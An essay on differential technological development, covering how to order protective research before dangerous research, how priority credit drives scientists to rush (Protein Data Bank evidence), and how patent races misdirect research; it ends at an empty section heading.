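# Ordering scientific discoveries so that protective research comes before dangerous research

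## What it means to put protective discoveries first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The order of discoveries matters because the same two discoveries can do great harm in one order and very little in the other.

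In virology, gain-of-function researchers alter a pathogen, or breed it in the laboratory, until it gains a new property such as spreading more easily. Other scientists are trying to make universal vaccines, which would work against a whole class of pathogens instead of a single strain. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg compares the two and recommends speeding up work on the vaccines. Suppose (the dates are invented) that a method for making one class of virus more contagious appears in five years, and a universal vaccine against that class in fifteen. For ten years, people could make the more contagious virus and nobody would have a defence against it. If the dates were swapped, the world would still have both discoveries by year fifteen, but the method would never have existed without the vaccine.

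Those ten years are the unprotected period, the time between the arrival of a dangerous discovery and the arrival of protection against it. A dangerous discovery is a finding or technology that raises the chance of large-scale harm, even if it also has benefits. A protective discovery lowers the risk from another discovery by making it safer, defending against it or replacing it. Publication alone shouldn't count as arrival, because a vaccine that exists only in a journal article doesn't protect anyone.

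Sandberg also gives the historical example of vaccines. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks that if they had come first, they would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. That is probably too optimistic, because a form of protection may have existed in China before Columbus sailed, and it did not prevent those epidemics. Sandberg himself notes that Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox in 1549 and that the practice may be several centuries older.

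### Bostrom's proposal and its later versions

Bostrom arrived at the proposal because he doubted that bans would work. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, he argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. There are too many independent powers and too little surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, because one breach could end humanity.

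People can affect how fast technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing the "implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" does it.

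Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the recommendation into a principle of retarding dangerous and harmful technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. In the passage leading up to the principle, which Wen (2024) quotes in *Differential Technology Development*, Bostrom writes that a technology's effects depend on when it is developed, by whom and in what context, and that funders can change these factors by providing or withdrawing money.

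Bostrom used the same wording in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It replaces "implementation" in the 2002 version with "development", which directs the advice more towards researchers. It also adds nature to technology as a source of risk, so a system for deflecting asteroids would now qualify for special treatment.

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom also lowered the bar for danger, applying the principle to anything that could devastate civilisation. He defined this as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. When the ideal order is out of reach, he advised keeping the gap between the dangerous discovery and the protective one short, so that other countermeasures, or luck, can get the world through it. He conceded that a better order does not solve the problem on its own if protection is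 much harder to develop than the thing it protects against, or if destruction keeps the advantage however far technology advances.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, gave a more modest version in *The Precipice* (2020). He writes that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may still reduce existential risk. This version has a political advantage because it doesn't require anyone to slow anything down. A 2020 post for Convergence Analysis points out that people generally like new technology, research funding and access to knowledge, so attempts to restrict them may meet far more resistance than attempts to advance something useful.

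The same post describes how other writers extended the idea beyond technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which would include solving certain problems about values and decisions before anyone builds a superhuman AI. More recently, Fist, Burga and Hwang's *Preparing for Launch* (2025) urged the United States to shape the sequence of AI progress by accelerating beneficial and defensive technologies.

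All these versions assume that somebody can tell protective technologies from the rest, and Bostrom's 2002 list shows that this is open to dispute. It included surveillance, and also superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, which he thought could help with many other dangers. Nielsen (2024) remarks in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that many people regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and suspects that few would now count work on superintelligence as protective.

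### From whether to when

Another idea of Bostrom's, the technological completion conjecture, partly explains why one would change the order of discoveries rather than try to prevent some dangerous ones altogether, even if the world would be better off without them. According to the conjecture, as Sandberg quotes it, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

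Taken literally, this claim cannot be right, as Sandberg admits. Intelligent life has finite time and resources, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple machines must remain unbuilt. The version worth arguing about is that an advanced civilisation can acquire any significant capability if it wants to, and it may be enough for an individual or a small group to want it. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Examples like this are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember the old ideas that somebody eventually built and forget the others.

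A better argument rests on the number of laboratories that could act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose fifty laboratories could each make and release a harmful discovery. All of them mean well, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging that the benefits outweigh the harm. The chance that all fifty hold back is 0.95 to the power of fifty, or about 8 percent. So there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one releases the discovery, even though almost all of them judge correctly.

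Sandberg notices that the same arithmetic favours protective work. A good vaccine project does not need every funder to see its merits, and it can go ahead if one of them does. (The one has to be rich enough, which the arithmetic leaves out.)

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them expensive to pursue, so societies partly decide which technologies have commercial potential. This is a fair objection to the 2002 argument but a weaker one to the completion conjecture. The conjecture has no deadline, so even a sixty-year delay doesn't contradict it. That also makes it very hard to refute, and it would be a mistake to rely on it much. The case for attending to order doesn't need the conjecture to be strictly true.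 Bostrom claimed in 2019 that even if every technology that people can develop will be developed, it can still matter when. If some bans do hold, the order still matters for the other technologies.

How much the order of discoveries can be changed depends on how they relate. Some must come before others. A telescope requires clear glass, and a society that still relies on flint axes is unlikely to have jet planes. But many lines of research advance slowly and separately, and Sandberg argues that the order in which they finish is then largely accidental. Some inventions, such as semaphore systems for long-distance signalling, become possible long before anybody puts in the effort to make them. The virology pair falls somewhere between these cases. Scientists can't tailor a vaccine to an engineered strain until they know the strain, but they could develop a vaccine against the whole class of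 viruses beforehand, which is much of its appeal to anyone who wants protection to come first.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest attempt to make the idea usable by research funders or regulators. It sorts protective technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in his own chapter.

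A safety technology modifies the dangerous one so that it does less damage. Carbon capture does this for a fossil-fuel power station. So does the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The locks were mandatory, but the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes from this that order matters even on a small scale, because safety features often become useless when engineers add them late.

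A defensive technology reduces the harm from a dangerous technology without changing the dangerous technology itself. The universal vaccine is an example. Sandberg's own examples are seat belts, crumple zones and airbags. A crumple zone is part of the car, so it could just as well be called a safety technology, but the choice of label makes little difference.

Substitutes provide the same benefit as a dangerous technology at less risk. Solar power can replace fossil fuels, and newer chemicals replaced the ones that destroyed ozone. Some researchers have proposed using a transmissible virus to spread vaccines through wild animals, to stop diseases before they reach people. A self-spreading virus is hazardous, and a non-viral way of delivering the vaccine might achieve the same end without that hazard. Once substitutes are cheap enough, they also reduce demand for the dangerous technology,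 whereas a vaccine against a dangerous virus leaves the method for making that virus just as available.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that putting protective discoveries first is practical only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are "sometimes viable". Encryption may be the clearest example. A fully developed quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption now in use, and cryptographers have known this for long enough to design systems that can withstand it. They could foresee the danger because it follows from what the machine is designed to do, and they could start work on the defence without a working quantum computer.

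Most cases are less clear-cut. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, which suggests that money can change timing, but Sandberg considers them bad models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in an arms race. Sandbrink and colleagues have also become more guarded. In their original 2022 abstract, they called differential technology development a "responsible innovation principle" and said it could still help after a harmful technology had spread widely. In the December 2023 revision, they call it one "lens" among others, useful for generating options that people should then examine more broadly. The later description seems right, because the approach works only sometimes.

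### Hazard rate, state risk and step risk

The risk of catastrophe during an unprotected period depends on how long the period lasts and on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 1 percent a year, the risk is about 9.6 percent over ten unprotected years and about 18 percent over twenty.

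State risk is risk that builds up in this way for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of asteroids. If we have no means of deflecting them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. Step risk comes from the advance to a new technology itself, however long the advance takes. Some papers, including *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), call it "transition risk" instead. The usual example is very powerful AI. If the danger depends on whether the first such system behaves as its makers intend, waiting ten more years reduces it only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

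Whether a danger is a state risk or a step risk affects how late protection can arrive and still be useful. A late vaccine against a state risk still ends the exposure, and each year sooner it arrives removes a year of hazard. Protection against a step risk helps only if it arrives before the step is taken. Many dangerous discoveries carry both kinds of risk. In the virology example, the step risk is an accident during the experiment that first produces the more contagious virus, and the state risk is the continuing possibility that someone will repeat the experiment carelessly or maliciously.

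Sandberg reports an argument that moving to advanced AI is risky, but that remaining without it leaves the world exposed to other dangers, so humanity should approach AI cautiously but without dawdling. He adds that whether the argument is correct remains widely debated.

### Order, pace and gradualness

People who worry about a technology often say that they want it to come more slowly. In *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2021), distinguishes three things they may mean. They may want the technology to come after some specific protective development, to advance in many small steps instead of a few large jumps, or just to be further off. A commenter on the post gives biological examples: cheap desktop DNA printers should come after good systems for screening what people print; gene drives, which push a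 genetic change through a wild population, should enter the environment gradually so that people can watch how they behave; and editing heritable human genes should wait until society has had time to develop norms for it.

If order is the concern, delay has no value in itself. If the protective discovery is equally likely to come first whether the dangerous one is five or fifty years away, there is no reason on this ground to prefer fifty. A general slowdown can even make things worse. In the earlier example, the contagion method arrives in year five and the vaccine in year fifteen. If all research ran at half speed, the method would arrive in year ten and the vaccine in year thirty, lengthening the unprotected period from ten years to twenty. At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the risk during that period would nearly double. Delaying only the method by ten years would have eliminated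 the unprotected period. For this sort of reason, according to the EA Forum's entry *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered his proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

The example leaves out that slowing all research also gives laws, norms and institutions more time to develop, and helps against dangers that nobody has thought to prepare for. Aird calls this protection less targeted than a better order but also less brittle. A plan to have a particular vaccine ready before a particular dangerous discovery fails if a different discovery is made instead.

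Gradual progress helps in a different way. Small steps give people warnings while the stakes are still low, and they give researchers more time to see roughly what the mature technology will look like and design protection to fit. Gradual progress also makes a good order more likely but does not guarantee one, because a technology can advance slowly for thirty years and still reach its dangerous stage before anyone has worked on a defence.

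### Rewards for being first

Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds any. He writes that a realistic picture would replace the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations". Ord similarly complained in an interview with Andy Fitch that societies often push their most talented people into developing new technologies and put little emphasis on managing them. Nielsen describes the task as aligning the institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development, which implies that they are not yet aligned with it.

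The trouble is that those institutions reward being first, regardless of what else the world has discovered by then. Scientists earn credit by publishing first, which they call priority, and firms earn patents by filing first. A virologist who finds the contagion method in year five gets the credit in year five, whether or not a vaccine exists. Holding the method back until the vaccine was ready would earn nothing extra, and over ten years a rival would very likely publish it.

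## How credit for being first shapes what scientists publish and when

Scientists cannot own most of what they discover. Nobody can charge a fee for using a law of nature, and patents on protein shapes have always been rare, even when the shapes are useful to drug companies. The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in 1957 that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one": other people's recognition that a particular scientist produced the result. Scientists win that recognition by being first, and their careers depend on it because it leads to grants, promotions and prizes.

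Scientists also fight over credit for being first. Newton and Leibniz quarrelled about who had invented calculus, and when Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier both claimed the discovery of HIV, the American and French governments had to negotiate a settlement. More often a scientist gets scooped, meaning another team working on the same problem publishes first. In a survey Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists said this had happened to them at least once.

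### Why the runner-up gets less

The second team to publish may have done just as much work as the first, without any help from it. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, argue that the second team gets a smaller reward because it cannot prove that it would have finished unaided, since anyone can read the first paper once it is out. Hill and Stein (2023) summarise this argument in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* and add that the same problem may make credit difficult to share, even where society would gain from sharing it.

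The priority rule has real advantages. It gives people a reason to work hard on problems that others care about, and a reason to publish, since a secret discovery earns no credit. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted scientists, who treat knowledge as something for everyone to use, with technologists, who want the income from it. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) described priority as the incentive scheme that gets scientists to disclose what they know. (Firms in a patent race compete for profits instead.)

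But the rule encourages openness only at the end of a project. Until then, scientists have good reason to hide what they are doing. Of the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed, 80 percent said they rarely or never circulate their findings before a journal publishes them. This would be bad for a dangerous discovery, because colleagues who might have started work on a defence would not hear of the discovery until it was published, at the same time as everyone else.

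### How long to work on a discovery

Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) turned much the same complaint into a mathematical model.

Two scientists have the same idea and work on it in secret. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and the more she invests, the likelier she is to succeed. If the project does start, she chooses how long to let it mature, *m*. Its quality, *Q*(*m*), rises with time, but more and more slowly. The project also has a potential, *P*, which is what a perfect answer would be worth in recognition, so the finished work is worth *P* × *Q*(*m*). Whoever finishes first gets a share *a* of that value, and the other gets a smaller share *b*. If π is her chance of finishing first and *r* is the rate at which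 she discounts the future, she picks the *m* that maximises

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*].

An extra month improves the work, but it also delays the reward and lowers π. She doesn't know whether she has a rival, or how far along the rival is. Hill and Stein prove that both scientists will choose the same *m*. They choose a shorter one when first place earns much more credit than second, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when there is likely to be a rival.

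A project's potential, *P*, makes scientists rush by increasing competition. Both scientists invest more in trying to start a promising project, which makes each of them likelier to have a rival, so both rush. *P* by itself gives a scientist no reason to hurry, because it multiplies the whole expression. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their most careless work on the questions they consider most important.

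Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) built a similar model in which researchers choose a sample size. Larger samples take longer to collect, so researchers settle for smaller ones as competition increases, and their findings become less reliable.

Neither model will suit every kind of research. Hill and Stein point out that scientists must agree beforehand on which projects are promising, and must lose out by coming second. The quality of the work must also depend on steady effort, because an extra six months may not improve work that depends on a sudden breakthrough.

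### Measuring haste in the Protein Data Bank

Structural biology fits these conditions well. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 of these structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

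They estimated a structure's potential by predicting how highly cited it would be over three years, using only facts a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. To measure competition, they looked for cases where one team's structure was released when another team had already deposited a near-identical one. The archive keeps each deposit confidential until its release, which usually coincides with publication, so the two teams had been racing.

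They measured haste as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the months or years spent growing the crystal, so they treat their timing results more cautiously. Their measure of quality is much better than those available in most fields. It combines the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data the scientist set aside for testing, and the number of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks all three, and none depends on how important the protein is.

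Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of roughly 60 percent. Scientists finished them more than two months faster and at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein considered whether important proteins are harder to solve, which could also explain the effect. When they controlled for protein size, a strong predictor of quality, the effect shrank by only about a tenth. They also considered whether careless scientists might be drawn to glamorous projects. When they compared each senior scientist's projects with one another, the quality gap remained, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

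A better test uses scientists who have less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins and put them in the archive. Only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of everyone else's. If quality fell with potential only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall just as steeply in these groups, but it fell much less steeply. The two kinds of scientist did work of about the same quality on unimportant proteins, and the gap opened only as potential rose. From the difference between the two slopes, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saves over four months.

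The 0.4 is probably the safer figure to quote, since the 0.7 may include difficulty that protein size doesn't capture. But the 0.4 could be too low. Quality fell somewhat with potential even in the structural-genomics groups, and if that is because they race a little too, subtracting their slope removes part of the effect of racing.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, randomly varied the details, and got 309 complete replies. Those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, and those who expected a middling journal put it at 57 percent. In a second scenario, people who were fairly sure that nobody else was working on the problem said they would take 17 months to finish, while those who were fairly sure they had a rival said 11 months. The second group also planned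 3.4 percent fewer checks overall, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment.

These answers are about imaginary projects, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a check. But the assignment was random, unlike in the archive data, and the survey also covered other fields. Hill and Stein sent it to nearly 100,000 researchers, in fields from ecology to optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete replies. In every field, people said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biology differed mainly in that a project's promise did more to make people expect rivals, so haste may do less harm to the most important work in other fields.

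Other teams eventually repair most of the damage to quality, but they usually have to start again from a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The range is wide because they let the cost of a structure vary from $80,000 to $160,000 and because it is hard to tell which repeats were repairs. They call the estimate conservative because it leaves out the cost of delay. The bottom of the range does seem conservative, since it includes only repeats that clearly improved on the original. But the top includes every repeat, and some scientists would surely have solved the same protein again even if nobody had rushed.

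### What it costs to be scooped

Scientists hurry like this because finishing first brings more reward than finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025) measured that difference in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the published version of their earlier draft, using 1,611 races in the same archive. In each race, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out, so it had finished the work on its own and would probably have had priority if the winner had been slower.

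The losers of these races did worse than the winners, but not disastrously. They were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish, compared with 88 percent of winners who did. They were about 20 percent less likely to get into one of the ten leading journals. They also received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, which means the loser got about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Many economic models of such races assume that the loser gets nothing. Winners were a little more likely to come from highly ranked universities, which could exaggerate the penalty, but controlling for this and many other factors barely changed the results.

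Most of the citation penalty comes from editors. When both papers in a pair reached a ranked journal, the loser had 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer once Hill and Stein accounted for which journal each paper appeared in. The losers had a dated deposit to prove that they had finished independently and were still cited less, which suggests that the verification problem doesn't fully explain the runner-up's smaller reward. Editors at leading journals want novelty, and a paper that had not been submitted to one of those journals before its rival came out rarely, if ever, got in.

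Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and those near the start of their careers received 34 percent fewer. Established laboratories have some protection. When a little-known team scooped a well-known one, the well-known team still received 54 percent of their combined citations.

Scientists believe the penalty for being scooped is much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a paper they had just submitted. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the archive. They expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner's. Multiplying the chance by the penalty gives a rough expected loss of 16 percent of citations using their estimates, and about 0.6 percent using the archive's figures. Hill said that scientists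 think the consequences "are catastrophic when they're probably not" (Kellogg Insight, *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, 2025). But scientists act on what they believe, so the pressure they feel to hurry probably reflects the larger estimate more than the smaller one.

### From haste to order

Both studies concern speed, quality and credit, and neither measures whether dangerous discoveries arrive before protective ones. Haste alone would do little to change that order. Bringing the contagion method forward by four months would hardly change the ten-year gap in the earlier virology example, and the gap would stay the same if the vaccine's developers hurried just as much.

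The argument that credit puts discoveries in a dangerous order also requires that a scientist who holds back a finished discovery until protection exists will lose credit to one who doesn't. This follows from Hill and Stein's model, though they didn't set out to show it. Suppose a scientist has finished her work and waits for some further time *d*. Waiting postpones her reward and lowers her chance of being first without improving the work, so the best *d* for her career is zero. If *d* is longer than the largest gap the model allows between two rivals' starting dates, she is certain to lose to any rival who managed to start.

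Her loss is harder to estimate, but the 21 percent penalty is probably too low for her case, because the losers in the archive came second by months and many had already submitted their papers. A virologist who waited ten years for a vaccine would be offering journals a result that everyone in her field had known for most of a decade. She might recover some of the credit by changing the project. Teams that had not yet deposited their structure when they learned they had been scooped took 1.4 years longer than other losers and used the time to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, which offset part of the penalty.

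Neither study provides direct evidence, which would require comparing scientists who held a finding back for safety with rivals who went ahead. The step is therefore an inference, but a modest one. It requires only that the scientist has capable rivals and that coming second earns less than coming first, and Hill and Stein have measured the second condition. The inference is weakest where a discovery is so difficult or obscure that nobody else is close to making it. It is also weaker for famous laboratories, which lose little by coming second, while young scientists are the least able to delay.

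The priority rule rewards scientists for being first, whether their work is protective or dangerous. The first team to publish the structure of the coronavirus spike protein, an important input to the Covid-19 vaccines, received more than 10,000 citations in five years. A race for credit can bring protection sooner when scientists find protective work exciting. But they would have received much the same credit for being first to show how to make the virus spread faster, if that had been the most exciting problem of the year.

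Haste may also lengthen the unprotected period by making protective research less useful. Designing a drug around a protein requires an accurate structure. Hill and Stein cite two common thresholds, one for the detail in the X-ray data and one for the fit of the model. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the first and about 45 percent miss the second, and drugs are less likely to target structures that miss these thresholds. When somebody did improve on a structure, it took 3.1 years on average. So a team that saves a few months by rushing may delay a drug by years if the structure isn't good enough and nobody hurries to redo it. This is only a possibility, since the average covers every kind of protein and other factors may explain which proteins drugs target.

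Structural biologists who had crystallised a protein used to announce it, often in print, and others would usually leave them alone to solve the structure. This gave them a claim before they had finished, so they had time to be careful. Under a similar custom, a virologist could have waited for a vaccine without losing her claim. The custom worked while the field was small, but it became too hard to enforce as more scientists joined and the supply of unsolved proteins shrank. Structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

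## How patent races decide which problems firms solve first

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a fixed term, usually 20 years from filing, in return for describing it publicly. A firm can patent a vaccine but can't reserve the problem of how to make one. The structural biologists' old custom, by contrast, gave a scientist a claim on a protein before she had solved it. Until somebody files for a patent, any number of firms can work on the same problem, and the first to file gets the right.

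When firms compete to be the first to patent an invention, economists call it a patent race. In a well-known example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent.

The earnings of a patent race's winner depend on what buyers will pay, not on who else the invention might hurt or whether anyone has found a way to protect them.

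### Good problems, solved too early

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) conclude that when researchers compete, "good problems are tackled too soon". The number of researchers in their model is fixed, so there can be too much research on some problems and too little on others, but not too much overall.

The simplest example has two researchers and two problems. One researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 0.5, and two working independently solve it with probability 0.75. The second researcher adds only 0.25 because half of the time the first would have succeeded anyway. The less valuable problem is worth 1 and the more valuable one is worth *z*.

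Economists compare competition with the choices of a planner, an imaginary person who assigns researchers to problems to produce the most value for society. If the planner puts both researchers on the better problem, the expected value is 0.75*z*. If she puts one on each problem, the expected value is 0.5*z* + 0.5. She should put both on the better problem only if *z* is at least 2.

If two competing firms both work on the better problem, each has an equal chance of winning it, so each expects half of 0.75*z*, or 0.375*z*. A firm that switched to the lesser problem would expect 0.5. Both therefore work on the better problem as soon as *z* reaches 4/3.

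When *z* is between 4/3 and 2, both competitors work on a problem that a planner would assign to only one of them. At *z* = 1.6, they produce an expected value of 1.2 together, but would produce 1.3 if one switched to the other problem. Neither switches, because the one who switched would cut her own expected earnings from 0.6 to 0.5, while raising her rival's from 0.6 to 0.8. Much of what the second researcher expects to earn comes from a prize that the first would have won without her.

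In the full model, which has many problems, researchers crowd onto the better ones until none is a better bet than the least valuable problem anyone works on. When switching problems is costly and new problems keep arriving, the research is worth no more to society than if everyone had worked on that least valuable problem. In a rough calculation based on published estimates of patent values, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that competition delivers about 28 percent of the value a planner would get.

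That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, so the direction of the bias is more believable than its size. In a version where researchers never move on to a second problem, the planner does at most about 20 percent better than competition. If moving costs nothing and researchers never get in each other's way, competition is efficient.

### Why a planner can afford to wait

A planner is also less rushed than competitors, because a problem that nobody solves today will still be there tomorrow. Hopenhayn and Squintani illustrate this with researchers who duplicate more of each other's work. One succeeds with probability 3/8 and two with probability 1/2, and the problems are worth 3 and 1. If there is only one period, the planner expects 1.5 whether she puts both researchers on the better problem or one on each. If there is a second period, splitting them is worth 2.55 and concentrating them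 2.50. She may have to leave one problem over for the second period, and she would prefer it to be the one worth 3. (The duplication matters here. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, a second period leaves her threshold at exactly 2.)

Two competitors in the same position both start on the better problem, because each expects a payoff of 1.25 from it and about 0.90 from switching to the lesser one. A researcher who leaves a good problem for later gets only half the benefit, since her rival is just as likely to solve it, and with a hundred rivals she would get almost none.

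Stronger patents would not fix this, because researchers in the model already earn the full value of their solutions. Hopenhayn and Squintani blame the lack of property rights in unsolved problems. Someone who owned a problem could decide how many researchers to hire and when, without worrying that a rival would solve it first. The owner of a dangerous problem could also wait for protective research, but would need a reason to do so.

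### When the better problem is dangerous

Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that whoever solves a problem earns exactly what the solution is worth to society. They do this to show that competition misdirects research even when rewards match social value. The assumption does not hold for dangerous discoveries, so the example below extends theirs to cover such discoveries and is not from their paper.

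This example again uses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 and two periods. Solving the better problem is worth 3 to the finder and solving the lesser one is worth 1, but the lesser solution also protects people from the better one. If somebody solves the better problem first, society suffers a harm of 4, none of which falls on the finder. Solving both in the same period does no harm. The table shows the expected value to society of each first-period choice, assuming the planner makes the best choice available in the second.

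| Where the two researchers start | Without the danger | With the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the better problem | 3.38 | 0.06 |
| One on each | 3.31 | 2.00 |
| Both on the protective problem | 3.00 | 2.69 |

The planner would start both researchers on the better problem if it weren't dangerous, but because of the danger she starts both on the protective one. They have a 75 percent chance of solving it. Success is worth 1 and makes the better problem safe to attempt in the second period, which adds another 2.25 on average. If they fail, her best remaining choice is to put one researcher on each problem, which is worth 1.00. She would start this way even if the harm were less than 4, as long as it was above 1.25.

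Competitors start on the more rewarding problem however much it harms society, because they don't bear the harm themselves. If a rival is working on that problem, a researcher's expected payoff is 1.69 from working on it too and 1.16 from starting on the protective problem. If both fail at first, they try the more rewarding problem again. Society's expected value is then about −0.38, so it would be better off with no research at all.

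A single firm that employed both researchers and bore none of the harm would also start with the dangerous problem, so that order is profitable even without a race. The race makes the order hard to correct. A competitor who started on the protective problem out of conscience would give up almost a third of her expected earnings, and her rival would still work on the dangerous one.

### Races to the quick invention

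In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) identify two ways firms choose the wrong research. Firms race to make easy inventions of lower value, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the inventions' value to society.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) use the example of an epidemic to explain patent races in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*. A vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6 if neither exists yet, and once one is invented, the value of the other falls by half. Inventing the vaccine first is therefore worth 10 + 3 = 13 in total, compared with 6 + 5 = 11 for inventing the treatment first. When many firms are at work, both inventions will come soon in any case, so a planner would have every firm start on the vaccine.

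Now suppose that a firm is twice as likely to finish the treatment in any given month. Per month of effort, the treatment then pays 12 for every 10 that the vaccine pays. A firm with many rivals cares mostly about winning the first prize, since it has only a small chance at the second, so it goes for the treatment. In the model, the resulting distortion is

(*N* − 1) × (*λ*_B *π*_B − *λ*_A *π*_A),

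where *N* is the number of firms, *λ* is how quickly a firm can expect to finish each project, *π* is what the project pays if it comes first, A is the vaccine and B is the treatment. The distortion grows with every firm that enters. Raising the rewards for a whole field can therefore make its direction worse, because higher rewards attract more firms.

Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of the problem from the drug projects that firms started between January and June 2020, largely before governments began to subsidise Covid-19 vaccines heavily. A planner would have had 74 percent more firms working on vaccines. But only about a tenth of that gap would have remained if firms had earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore caused a fairly small part of the gap in this case, and most of it arose because firms could expect to collect only part of a vaccine's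 value.

Correcting the direction of research is harder than increasing the amount. Suppose a firm develops a treatment for a disease. If a vaccine was also feasible, the government should have offered less for the treatment so that firms would try the vaccine first; otherwise, it should have offered the full amount. The treatment is identical in both cases, so a patent examiner can't tell them apart by looking at it. Bryan and Lemus therefore argue that policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and ordinary prizes don't, so they may send research in the wrong direction even when they produce the right amount of it. Another version of their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that patents and prizes may do worse than having no policy. Anyone who wanted protection to come first would face the same difficulty,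 because they would need to know whether a defence was feasible when firms pursued the dangerous product.

Firms crowd onto the best problems in Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory and onto the easiest in Bryan and Lemus's. These predictions overlap because Hopenhayn and Squintani count ease as part of what makes a problem attractive. The theories differ on the mechanism. In Bryan and Lemus's model, researchers switch problems freely and don't duplicate each other's work, and Hopenhayn and Squintani accept that the distortion they describe may disappear under those conditions. Neither theory assumes that firms prefer dangerous research, but in both, a dangerous invention comes early if it is lucrative or quick to develop.

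### Research that outlasts its patent

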